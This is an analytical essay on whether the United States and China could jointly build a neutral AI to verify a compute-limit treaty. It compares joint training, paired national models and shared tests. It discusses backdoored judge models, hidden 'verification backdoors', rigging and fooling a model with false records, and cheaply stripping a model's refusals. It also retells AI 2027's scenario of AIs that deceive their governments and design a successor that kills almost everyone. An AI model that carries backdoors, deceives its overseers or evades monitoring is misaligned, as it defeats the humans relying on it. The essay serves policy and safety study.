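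Security measures could not stop the mixed teams from learning. After a few years, engineers from both countries would know how to train such a model, and both governments would have the data and the code. Each government could then build its own version at home and use it for whatever it liked.

Because neither hall can run the model alone, either state can stop it by switching off its own half. A state that had broken the treaty could do this before the model finished examining the evidence.

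## Whether joint building would make an AI neutral

If the two halls worked, neither state switched off its half, and the model reported that an American data centre had broken the treaty, the American government would have to decide whether to accept the answer. The space station's partners never faced such a choice about a module. The crew can tell whether Columbus is leaking air, and nobody gains from a leak. An AI adviser has to work, but it also has to be believed when its answer hurts one side, and that side has a motive to call it faulty.

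The accused government probably knows what happened in its own data centre. If the accusation against the Americans is true, the model only has to make their denial hard for others to believe. If it is false, the Americans need a way to show that the model was wrong. A system that both sides had accepted as neutral would help in either case.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

To call an AI neutral is to make four claims: that neither rival built it alone, that neither controls it alone, that its answers favour neither, and that both can check all of this. One of these can be true of a system while the others are false. For example, a Moscow company built the space station's Zarya module, but the United States owns it.

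Joint building most directly affects who built the system, but even that can be less clear than it looks. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, a coding model it sells under its own name, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If the United States and China started from an existing model to save money, they would inherit the choices of whoever had trained it.

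Control of a jointly built model depends on the rules for hosting it, changing it and switching it off. Two states could build a model together and still give one of them the final say, as the International Space Station's partners did with NASA on many questions. Giving each state a veto would prevent this, but it would also make the model hard to repair. If the model failed to detect a method of cheating that one state was using, that state could veto the correction.

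Joint building does much less to ensure that the answers favour neither side. Each state could object to slanted training examples but might miss some, and two opposite slants would not necessarily cancel out. The partners could test for crude bias by giving the model the same records twice, labelled first as American and then as Chinese, to see whether its answer changed.

Even a model that passed this test could burden one side more than the other. Suppose it wrongly accuses one in every hundred data centres that obey the treaty. If the United States had 500 large centres and China had 100, roughly the ratio of their computing power in 2025, the United States would face about five false accusations and China about one. American negotiators might call this unfair, and Chinese negotiators might reply that a country with more data centres should expect more mistakes. The two governments would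 have to agree on what counts as fair before their engineers could train a model to be fair.

The hardest part is checking that the AI is neutral. A state that took part in the training would know which documents its people had read and which changes they had approved, but auditors can still miss a backdoor. Much of this knowledge would stay with the engineers, so political leaders would have to rely on their word, and might distrust people who had worked with the other side for years.

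### The case for building it together

If Chinese engineers had helped build the model and it gave a surprising answer, they could explain that answer to their own government. They might know, for instance, that the model often misclassified a cooling failure as hidden computing. They could also have vetoed any change they did not understand.

Joint building would give both governments a stake in the model. A government that had approved the data, the specification and every new version could not easily dismiss the model as a foreign trick the first time an answer went against it, because it would have to say which step it had been wrong to approve. Similarly, the Soviet Union accepted the American cable method for measuring nuclear explosions after both countries had tested it.

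In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about tools for checking AI agreements. They expect rivals who develop these tools together to trust the tools more and be more likely to use them.

However, a shared stake would give both governments a reason to keep quiet if the engineers discovered that the model had missed violations by both states.

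### The case against

An American model might contain mistakes, but the American government would not have to worry much about Chinese sabotage of it. If the two countries built a model together, each would have to worry about sabotage by the other. Each would learn something about the system but would also have a new reason to suspect it. If the model gave an answer that one side disliked, that side could blame the other's contribution.

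A joint model might also be weaker than either side's own. Both states would withhold their secret data and probably their best training methods, and they might settle arguments over the specification with vague wording that both could accept.

This weakness would matter more for a judge than for most machines, because the states would be trying to fool it. A state could use its stronger national model to write false records. If it also had a copy of the joint model, it could keep revising the records until the copy accepted them.

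### American distrust of Chinese models

American politicians already treat a model's origin as a reason to distrust it. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The chairmen wrote that a company adopting a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". They compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. They thought the models would be harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from.

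The chairmen's recommendations suggest that control alone would not satisfy them. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees acknowledged that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The chairmen still wanted to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a ban might also cover a model that China had only helped to develop. Congress would then have to make an exception before American officials could use the model to check a treaty.

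According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This behavior resembles a backdoor, but the finding does not show that anyone planned it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that Chinese systems can spread Communist Party ideology and security flaws "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, even an honest Chinese contribution to a joint model could worry the Americans.

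The report is better evidence of political attitudes than of what the models do, and those attitudes vary. Many American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and work well. President Trump had just returned from a friendly meeting with Xi when the chairmen published their findings. His administration was considering a milder rule that would only require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

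The chairmen also said little about Chinese trust in American models. According to IANS, they found that one Chinese military project required DeepSeek and another called for models from four Chinese developers. This is weak evidence that China's army distrusts American models, because it could hardly have relied on American suppliers anyway.

### A jointly designed AI in fiction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario, written as a forecast, about a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the rivals replace their national systems with a joint one.

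By 2029 in this ending, both countries have built huge arsenals on the advice of their AIs. The AIs then propose a deal in which they will design a successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is for both countries to flourish, along with the hardware to run it. International monitors watch as the Americans replace their old system. But neither AI was loyal to its government. They have designed Consensus-1 to carry out a compromise between their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

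Consensus-1 would meet the first part of the test for neutrality, because systems from both countries designed it. It might even favour neither country. But neither government controls it, and the monitors can confirm only that the new system has replaced the old one, not what its goals are.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think it would be easy to make a jointly designed AI obey a treaty once researchers know how to make such systems reliably follow instructions, but they call this impossible today. They also describe a way to discourage cheating while the new system replaces the old ones. If a state broke the deal when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, the new system would already be running on 30 per cent of that state's computers and would oppose the state.

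The story exposes a weakness in the best argument for joint building, though it is not evidence that the events it describes will happen. The argument assumes that engineers on both sides understand what they have built. If they left most of the design to their national AIs, each government would be relying on its own AI's account of the joint AI.

### Safety work that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four kinds of AI safety research that rivals might do together. They asked whether each would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage.

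They thought two kinds were most suitable. The first was research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or a data centre. Rivals can often limit this work to facts they already know or have agreed to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The second was writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI accident, since these mostly record what both sides already know. States may still try to write such standards in their own favour.

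Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious about shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, because a partner could misuse it or plant a backdoor. Joint evaluations of AI models could reveal ways to get better performance from them, and testers might need privileged access. But tests on less sensitive subjects would avoid many of these problems.

Even building verification tools jointly carries a serious risk, because a state could hide a "verification backdoor" in a tool and later use it to pretend that it was obeying an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

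Their ratings are expert judgements and do not cover the joint training of a frontier model. Such training would do badly on all four of the same risks. It would produce a more capable model, teach each side the other's methods, expose sensitive data and give both sides many chances to tamper. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends working with other countries on verification standards even in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a proposal for an AI project run by the US government alone.

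The US and Chinese governments may soon have a channel for discussing such work. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up one on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Four ways to judge one data centre

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Suppose an American data centre with 10,000 chips declares that it spent 90 days only answering users' requests. If each chip can perform 400 trillion operations a second, the centre could have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in that time. A training run just over the treaty's limit would have needed about 3 per cent of them.

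The centre's job logs and electricity readings account for 96 per cent of its capacity. The operator says the chips were idle or broken for the rest of the time. The missing 4 per cent would have been enough for a banned run, so somebody has to judge whether the explanation is true.

Whether the two states need a judge depends on the limit they choose. They need one under the stricter limit. South Korean rules, however, use roughly 10^26 operations as a reference point for high-performance AI, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, and the American centre could not have reached that limit in 90 days even if it had spent all of that time on training.

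With one jointly trained model, the states would not have to decide what to do when two models disagreed. But the treaty's limit on training computation would also apply to the judge. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times that limit. The two governments would need an exemption for their project or would have to train the judge with less computing power than some models already in use.

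Two national models that must agree would avoid this problem, because Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models. Each state could use its best model and keep its methods secret. Suppose each model detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant centres, and their mistakes are independent. If both models must flag a centre, together they detect 81 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 0.25 per cent of compliant centres. If a flag from either model is enough, they detect 99 per cent of violations but wrongly flag almost 10 per cent of compliant centres.

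An American and a Chinese model might not make independent mistakes. Six Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American models, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The Chinese model could therefore have learned some of the American model's mistakes. If the two always made the same mistakes, comparing their answers would not reveal any of them.

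A more serious problem is that a state might rig its model. If a violation counts only when both models find it, the United States can protect itself by making its model always clear American data centres. If a centre is cleared only when both models clear it, China can use its model to block every clearance. Agreement between the models would still be useful when it went against a state's interests, because few people would doubt a violation at an American centre if the American model also found it.

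**A jointly built test** would make it harder to enter a dishonest model. Engineers from both countries could prepare 1,000 sets of records with known answers. Each side could produce some of these by running disguised training jobs on its own chips while the other watched. Each national model would have to pass before its judgements counted. If a model got all 1,000 right, the two sides could be 95 per cent confident that it would be wrong in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar cases.

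That figure would not apply to a backdoor, because the American model could pass the whole test and still ignore violations whenever a record contained a secret marker. The United States could also submit an honest model for testing and use another one later, unless China could check which version was running. But the test would be easy to share, because both sides could read every case and neither would have to explain how it trained its model.

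An openly published model would be the easiest to inspect if its developers published enough. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. The two states would need a fully open-source model to examine how it was made. Each could then run its own copy on the same records and compare the answers, so neither would have to trust the other as host.

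Publication would also let the operator of the data centre test false explanations on the model until it accepted one. Publishing a powerful general model would give everyone access to it. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen reported that one Chinese open-weight model had refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests, and that reducing this to between 3 and 6 per cent had cost an estimated $4,400. A small model that could only read data-centre records would be much safer to publish.

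The four designs meet different parts of the test for neutrality:

| Design | Neither built it alone | Neither controls it alone | Favours neither | Both can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jointly trained model | Yes | Only with shared hosting and vetoes | Uncertain | Partly |
| Two national models | No, each state builds one | Yes, if both must agree | Each may favour its builder | Each can check only its own |
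| Joint test of national models | Only the test | Only the test | Measurable on known cases | The test, but not the models |
| Openly published model | Depends on who trained it | Yes, each can run a copy | Uncertain | More fully than the others, but not completely |

None of the designs avoids the problem of secret records. Nobody can repeat the work of chips that were supposedly idle, so the check suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), repeating part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, would not help here. The judge would not help with a data centre that a state had kept secret either. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the same gap in their own proposals for monitoring chips.

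For this task, using two national models with the joint test looks better than joint training. The states would share only the test cases, and each could keep improving its own model. When the models gave different answers, inspectors could visit the centre and look for evidence that the chips had been idle. This arrangement would not produce a neutral AI, but the states could settle many ordinary cases without one.

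The case for joint training is stronger when nobody can write down the right answers in advance. Two states that wanted an AI to draft a peace settlement could not test it on 1,000 solved examples, because they would disagree about which settlements were fair. They would have to negotiate which values to build into the model, and each would want its own people present when engineers turned that agreement into training examples.
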